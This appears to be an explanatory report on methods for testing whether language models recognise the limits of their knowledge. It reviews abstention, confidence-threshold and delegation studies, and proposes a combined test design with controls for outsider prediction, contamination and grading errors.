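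Signals of refusal are easier to find than signals of correctness because whatever determines a refusal has to appear somewhere in the model's activity before it writes the refusal. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model may not represent whether its answer is correct. To test whether a model uses a correctness signal, researchers could remove the pattern that the probe reads and check whether the model gets worse at hedging or abstaining when it should, while still answering ordinary questions as well as before.

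## How to test whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge

Most testers cannot look at a commercial model's internal activity, so they judge its self-knowledge by which questions it answers and declines. The share it declines is easy to report but shows very little. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer all of them, and it declines 30. The table shows how the results depend on which 30 it declines.

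| Who chooses the 30 questions | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost | Right, of the 70 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12 | 18 | 42 (60%) |
| An outsider who sees only the questions | 24 | 6 | 54 (77%) |
| The model | 27 | 3 | 57 (81%) |

The abstention rate is 30 per cent in every row. The outsider might be another model, or a simple program that has learned that models tend to fail on obscure names and exact dates. It has no access to the model being tested, yet abstaining on the questions it picks leaves 12 more right answers than abstaining at random. Abstaining on the questions the tested model picks leaves only three more than that, and only those three suggest that the model can draw on its own state.

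A difference of three could also be luck. Suppose the model declined to give all 24 of the wrong answers that the outsider caught, plus three that the outsider missed. If the two were equally good at spotting wrong answers, chance alone would still give all three to the model one time in eight. A convincing test therefore needs many hundreds of questions.

Both sides of the comparison also have to answer the same number of questions, which is called matched coverage. Otherwise a model can look better just by declining more questions. If it answered only 40 questions and got 36 right, its accuracy would be 90 per cent, but it would have withheld 24 right answers.

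### Abstaining without following the threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a single line in the prompt can produce a high abstention rate. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved copies) of open models with three to eight billion parameters, covering four families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) at three stages of post-training each. The questions were short factual ones from two public datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA. After each question, Moon stated the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which tells a model to abstain if its chance of being right is below t. In some runs, Moon also added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 of the questions.

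| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also make a model abstain more, but with the line in place it lowered abstention by less than one percentage point. Other changes of wording also had larger effects than the threshold. At 0.75, asking for a short reply reduced abstention to 9 per cent. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold given, produced 55 per cent abstention.

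Moon also checked whether decisions about the same question were consistent. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, its estimated chance of being right should be below 50 per cent, so answering the same question at 0.9 is a reversal. Without the "I abstain" line, checkpoints had at least one reversal on 1.4 to 40.1 per cent of questions, with an average of 13.5 per cent. With the line, the highest figure was 7.6 per cent. When Moon counted only abstentions declared in the first sentence of a reply, the OLMo 3 checkpoints reversed themselves on 32 to 54 per cent of questions and the other families on at most 2.3 per cent. Some reversals may not be errors, since stating a threshold could change the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

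A flat abstention rate does not prove that a model ignores the threshold. If a model gives nearly all its answers less than an even chance of being right, it should decline nearly every question at both 0.5 and 0.9. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 97 per cent of the questions at 0.5. It got only about a third of them right when it had to answer, so such low estimates would be plausible. But better estimates could have identified more questions to answer. Moon took each model's P(True), the probability it gives that its answer is right, and corrected the scale using graded answers. When only answers with a corrected probability above 0.5 were accepted, the models answered an average of 46 per cent of the questions, with an average accuracy of 71 per cent. With the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7 per cent.

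To find out whether the models could apply a threshold at all, Moon supplied the probability. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated that the answer had, say, a 70 per cent chance of being right, gave the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70 per cent, the right choice is to answer when t is 0.5 and to abstain when t is 0.9. At 95 per cent, it is to answer both times. Moon measured:

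E = fall in P(give the answer) where the right choice changes − fall where it stays the same

Both falls are from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9. A model scores 1 if it follows the rule exactly and 0 if it ignores the threshold, and the average was 0.037. Two of the four families gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the stated probability, so for them the experiment did not completely replace self-assessment. Still, these models barely followed a threshold even when they were given the probability, so failing to follow one does not show that a model is unaware of its limits. A high abstention rate does not show that a model knows its limits either.

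Being able to apply a supplied probability does not guarantee success either. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this measure, but with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate on their own answers by only about three points.

Moon then compared the models' choices with what would have happened if they had declined the same number of questions, choosing those with the lowest P(True). Without the "I abstain" line, the models gave up about seven more right answers per 100 declined questions than they would have using P(True). This suggests they had information they did not use, but the result is fragile. The difference fell to about one, or rose to about 15, depending on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts, and some checkpoints did better than P(True). With the line, there was no clear difference.

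### Larger models

Larger models do respond to a stated threshold in some tests. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. GPT-4o got 63.7 per cent right when it had to choose an answer. They then added a fifth option, abstaining, and warned that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of the questions and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right. Declining the same number at random would have left its accuracy at about 63.7 per cent, so declining more than half the questions raised its accuracy by only about five points.

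The study's main claim is that confidence drives abstention, whether or not the confidence is accurate. The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence from its answer probabilities before it had the option to abstain. This confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as any of three other measures: how often GPT-4o got the question right across 20 other runs, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and the question's subject and style. The control for subject and style, which is the one relevant to a list of risky topics, was incomplete. The researchers used a separate language model to convert each question into a list of numbers, then kept a summary that captured 23 per cent of the variation.

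The researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a pattern to its internal activity. Steering towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5 per cent, and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7 per cent. They found the pattern by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it preferred one only weakly, so the pattern could contain a tendency to choose the abstention option as well as confidence in the answer. The accuracy of the answers Gemma gave changed only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent between the two extremes, so steering mainly changed how often it answered.

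In the last part of the study, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Abstention rose with the threshold, unlike in Moon's smaller models, but GPT-4o did not follow the rule closely. When its confidence was 80 per cent, it should have answered at any threshold up to 80 per cent, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at 46 per cent. Moon notes that GPT-4o declined 47 per cent of the questions at a threshold of 10 per cent, although a blind guess among four options has a 25 per cent chance of being right. One possible reason is that abstaining in this test meant consulting an "oracle" model, which could help GPT-4o reach the right answer whatever the threshold.

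The wording of the prompt also affected how often models abstained. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced almost no abstention in Gemma at most thresholds, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100 per cent. A tester who had tried only the original prompt would have concluded that thresholds had no effect on Gemma.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that raising the penalty for wrong answers barely changed how often ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, chose to answer. Their test, RiskEval, tells a model that it gains 1 point for a right answer and loses a set number, from 0.1 to 100, for a wrong one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure. The models still answered nearly everything, even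 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that most of them usually got wrong. Telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made hardly any difference.

When the researchers, rather than the models, applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence, every model scored better on that exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues take such gains as a sign that the models often had useful information about their own uncertainty but did not use it. The evidence for this is weak on the hardest questions, because all ten scores remained below zero, the score for declining every question. The improvement may show only that the models answered far too often.

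Several differences could explain why the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested responded and those in RiskEval did not. Kumaran and colleagues gave the threshold as a percentage and made abstaining a numbered option, whereas in RiskEval the model had to work out the threshold from the penalty. Testing both formats on the same questions could show whether models fail at the arithmetic or at judging what they know.

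### Opt-out tests for monkeys and models

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals, which cannot say how sure they are. One solution is to let the animal skip a test. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment of this kind that Hampton published in 2001. A rhesus macaque saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from others. On some trials, it could skip the test and receive a less preferred food. After long delays, the monkeys remembered less and skipped tests. On the tests they chose to take, they did well even after long delays.

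A monkey could skip the right tests without consulting its memory if it learned that tests after a long delay tend to go badly, just as a model could learn that questions about exact dates tend to go badly. Comparing tests with the same delay helps to rule this out. A monkey that followed only the delay would be just as likely to skip a test it could pass as one it would fail, so having a choice would not improve its accuracy at that delay. The monkeys' accuracy after long delays is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than the skipping itself, though it does not exclude every cue. For example, a monkey that was looking away when the picture appeared might skip the test because it remembers being distracted.

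Kornell, Son and Terrace measured other monkeys' confidence without requiring them to report it, by having them bet on answers they had already given. A high bet brought a large reward after a right answer and nothing after a wrong one, while a low bet always brought a small reward. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts the opt-out test because a model's reports about itself are hard to trust. A model can imitate the many descriptions of doubt in its training text. In the paper's Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on some earlier questions. It then either answers each new question or hands it to the teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. A model that knows its limits should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

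Ackerman first had each model answer all the questions alone, then compared those results with its decisions in the game. The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the topic, the length of the question and the type of answer required. For models whose token probabilities were available, it also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

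Many models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the correlation was weak. The highest across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, and few models showed a correlation on all four sets. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the spread of a model's answer probabilities, a measure of its confidence, the correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. So the models may have used their confidence more consistently than the first result suggests, and the first correlation may be weak partly because that confidence was often wrong.

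The models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30 per cent of the features that predicted a model would hand over a question were features of questions the models were relatively good at. For example, several models handed over more of the questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Some models handed over almost nothing, even to a teammate that had never made a mistake. In most cases, the team got clearly fewer answers right than its better member would have alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team beat both members' solo scores, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

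### Comparing a model with an outsider

Controls like Ackerman's remove only the cues that a researcher thought to list. A stronger test leaves the search for cues to a second model, which predicts which questions the first will get right. If it predicts this as well as the first model does, the first model's judgement need not draw on information that only it has. Ackerman credits Binder and colleagues (2024) and Song and colleagues (2025) with defining introspection by this contrast between what only the model can tell and what an outsider could also work out. Researchers often call a model's advantage over outsiders privileged access.

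The rival has to be strong. A small model that has never seen the first model's errors is easy to beat, and so is any model that predicts badly. One remedy is to have two models each predict both itself and the other, after seeing the same number of graded answers. The figures below are invented.

| | Predicting model A's successes | Predicting model B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% correct | 74% correct |
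| Model B | 70% correct | 72% correct |

Model A predicts itself ten points better than model B predicts it, but A also predicts B two points better than B predicts itself. A's lead is therefore probably due to better forecasting in general rather than privileged access to itself. Averaging the two differences (+10 for A and −2 for B) gives self-prediction an advantage of four points. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models in a similar way and also found only a small advantage.

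Moon used a comparison of this kind to test what a model learns when trained to abstain. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer a question if its corrected P(True) was above a threshold, either 0.5 or 0.9, and to decline otherwise. A control version was trained on another model's P(True) instead. On new questions, the version trained on its own P(True) was no better than the control at choosing which to answer. Moon concludes that OLMo 3 had learned a "difficulty prior", a general sense of which questions are hard, rather than self-knowledge. In the same experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own P(True) did help, but the advantage was small and came from one training run and 500 questions.

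The OLMo 3 result also shows why testers should use thresholds and wordings that were not used in the model's training. After training, the model answered 31 per cent of the questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17 per cent at the more lenient threshold of 0.3. Training at four thresholds instead of two reduced such reversals from 14.6 to 0.1 per cent of questions. Both versions failed when asked to reply in a few words. At a threshold of 0.75, that request raised the share of questions that the original, two-threshold version answered from 1 per cent to at least 93 per cent.

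Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can predict what it would have said. The model sees a question it has answered before, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing the original. To succeed, it has to work out which answer it gave. In a neutral version, the model is told that its original answer was lost, which measures how often answers change for other reasons. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best changed them only about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Ackerman could rule out random choice, a preference for implausible options and added noise as explanations. But if most models would find the same answer tempting, another model could also guess which one to avoid, so success doesn't prove that a model is predicting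 its own behavior.

### A combined test

Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is judging one's own performance, from control, which is acting on that judgement. Liu and colleagues describe both as parts of metacognition and cite studies that disagree about whether language models have it. Some of this disagreement may come from tests that measure the two together. The models in Moon's study had trouble acting on a judgement even when the prompt supplied it, and the confidence that models stated in RiskEval hardly affected what they did. A sound test of boundary awareness would measure monitoring and control separately.

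The table sets out such a test. Before the test begins, the tester has the model answer every question several times to record what it can and cannot do. The question families from WikiProfile, which ask for each fact in both directions and in several wordings, would be a good starting point.

| Part of the test | Counts for boundary awareness | Counts against | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
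| Each fact in several forms | Confidence falls only in the forms where the model fails | Equal confidence in every form | The model reacts to the subject, which is the same in all forms |
| Claims with limited evidence | The model applies a result to the cases it covers and flags the others | It applies the result everywhere, or hedges everywhere | A general habit of boldness or caution |
| Stated thresholds | Coverage falls as t rises, with few reversals, and accuracy stays above t | Flat coverage or frequent reversals | The wording of the abstention option causes the abstentions |
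| Real and invented names | The model answers about real people it knows and declines the rest | It describes invented people, or declines everyone with an unusual name | Strange-looking names put the model off |
| Unseen subjects | Its advantage over an outsider carries over | The advantage disappears | Training taught the model a list of risky topics |
| Repeated trials | Confidence is lower on questions where its answers vary or are often wrong | It is equally sure of answers it later changes | One lucky or unlucky attempt |
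| Answer, search or hand over | Its choices follow its own accuracy and change with the costs | It always searches, or never does | A fixed habit of asking for help |
| An outsider at matched coverage | The model keeps more right answers than the best outsider | The outsider does as well | Some questions are hard for every model |

Stated thresholds mainly test control. If a model fails such a test, the tester should repeat the question with the probability supplied, as Moon did. If the model then follows the rule, its self-assessment is the more likely cause of the original failure. If it still fails, the result reveals little about its self-knowledge.

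Asking for the same fact in several forms is a good test of monitoring. The two questions about Oasis and the Boardwalk involve the same band, club and event, so a general feeling that the subject is obscure cannot explain why a model would be sure of one answer and doubtful about the other. The outsider can still use the direction of the question as an easy cue, because reverse questions are usually harder. The tester should therefore compare reverse questions with each other and check whether the model can tell which ones it can answer.

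To test whether a model recognizes the limits of the evidence it is given, the tester can invent a drug trial, so that the model cannot already know the result. The tester tells the model that the drug worked in a trial of adults under 65, then asks whether it would work for a 50-year-old, in English and in French, and for an 80-year-old. The model should give the same answer in both languages for the 50-year-old and point out that the trial did not include anyone aged 80. A model that adds "consult your doctor" to all three answers has not shown that it can distinguish the patient the trial covers from the one it does not.

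A model could do well on PhantomBench's invented concepts by declining every unusual name. A better test would use three groups: obscure real people about whom the model knows a particular fact, equally obscure people about whom it doesn't, and invented people. The tester would build the invented names from first names and surnames as common as those in the other groups. A model that only recognises unfamiliar names would treat all three groups alike, or separate real people from invented ones. To answer about the first group and decline the second, it would need to recognise whether it knows the particular fact.

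The tester also needs questions close to the boundary of the model's knowledge. Wang and Lu's automatic search could find them, but it relies partly on the model's confidence, which the test is meant to check. A safer way to find the boundary is to ask each question several times without letting the model decline to answer.

Even a good signal can fail on subjects it wasn't calibrated on. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and used it to decide which PopQA questions to answer at a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than declining every question. When recalibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, it was just too cautious. A tester should therefore measure discrimination and calibration separately in each new subject.

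### Why one attempt is not enough

A model's accuracy on single attempts can overstate how reliably it answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, presents 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best of the 18 models tested got 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts right, but on average they were consistently right across repeated attempts and related versions for only 85.8 per cent of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4 per cent, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

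Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would get four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The failure rates also overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception, so the exam provides limited evidence about stored facts.

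It also measures whether models are right, not whether they know when they are likely to be wrong. It could measure both if the tester recorded the model's confidence on every attempt. A model aware of its limits would be less confident in the families where it sometimes fails. If its confidence stayed at 99 per cent throughout, it could not distinguish the easy questions it would get wrong from the ones it would get right.

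Repetition also matters for the comparison with an outsider. In the Delegate Game, models changed their original answer nearly 30 per cent of the time, so a single forced answer does not reliably show what a model would say later. With eight attempts at each question, the tester can estimate the model's chance of being right and compare its choices with that estimate. Testing 500 facts in four forms each would then require 16,000 forced answers, in addition to the trials where the model may decline to answer.

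### Answering, searching or handing over

In practice, a model often has better options than declining. It can search, or pass the question to a person. These choices reveal more than a refusal does, but only if searching has a cost. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, handing over earns nothing, and each search costs 0.3. Let p be the model's chance of being right alone and s its chance after a search. The expected scores are then:

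- Answer alone: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
- Search, then answer: 4s − 3 − 0.3 = 4s − 3.3
- Hand over: 0

| Chance alone (p) | Chance after searching (s) | Answer | Search | Hand over | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0 | Answer |
| 60% | 95% | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | Search |
| 60% | 70% | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0 | Hand over |

If searching carried no penalty, it would score 0.92 in the top row and beat answering alone. A model could then do very well by searching every time, even if it couldn't judge what it remembers. The penalty makes it worthwhile to recognise the questions it can already answer.

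The bottom two rows differ only in how much a search would help. To choose between them, the model has to judge what it could find on the web, which is knowledge about the world rather than about itself. The choice between answering and searching is therefore the evidence of whether the model knows its limits. A tester can raise the penalty for searching and see whether the model begins to answer the questions it is most likely to get right, or just searches less on all questions alike.

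The instructions should also explain what handing over achieves. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, an all-knowing oracle was available to help, and in Ackerman's game the value of handing over depended on the teammate. A fixed reward for handing over avoids both complications.

### Contamination and grading errors

A published test can end up in the training data of later models, which may then learn the right behaviour for those particular questions. For example, a model that has read a list of PhantomBench's invented names could decline every question about them without detecting any gap in its knowledge. The same is true of a model that has read about questions that trip up chatbots, or that developers have trained to say "I don't know" to questions from the test. Memorised answers, the main danger for an ordinary exam, matter less here because the tester measures what each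 model can answer and then checks whether the model can tell. A memorised answer counts as knowledge, so the model should be confident in it.

Keeping most of the questions private reduces this risk, and Kelly and colleagues have released only about a fifth of theirs. Testers can also easily invent new people and drug trials for each round. With open models, a tester can search the published training data for the questions. Moon found that 86 of the 1,000 questions overlapped with the post-training data, and leaving them out did not change any of the main conclusions. Moon did not check the much larger set of pre-training text.

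Grading errors can be as large as the effect a tester is looking for. Moon used a language model to grade the replies and checked a random sample of 240 against labels made without knowing which model had written each reply. The grader agreed with the labels on 97.1 per cent, while a simpler grader, which looked for the listed answer in the text, agreed on only 83.8 per cent. Even the better grader's error rate amounts to about three questions in 100, the same number that separated the model from the outsider in the worked example.

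The two graders also disagreed about what counts as abstaining. Among replies to the stated rule without the "I abstain" line, 12.7 per cent declared an abstention in their first sentence. The language model counted another 7.7 per cent as abstentions because they gave no definite answer. The choice of grader reversed one of the study's findings. With the language model as grader, checkpoints were about six percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, but with the simpler grader they were about three points less likely.

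Grading mistakes can also give the outsider an unfair advantage. If the grader often rejects right answers about people who have several names, an outsider trained on its grades will learn to predict a wrong answer whenever such a person comes up. It will then seem to predict the model's mistakes when it has learned to predict the grader's. People should therefore check the grades by hand, starting with the questions that either the model or the outsider declined but not both, since the other questions cannot affect which of them does better. The worked example could have as few as six such questions.
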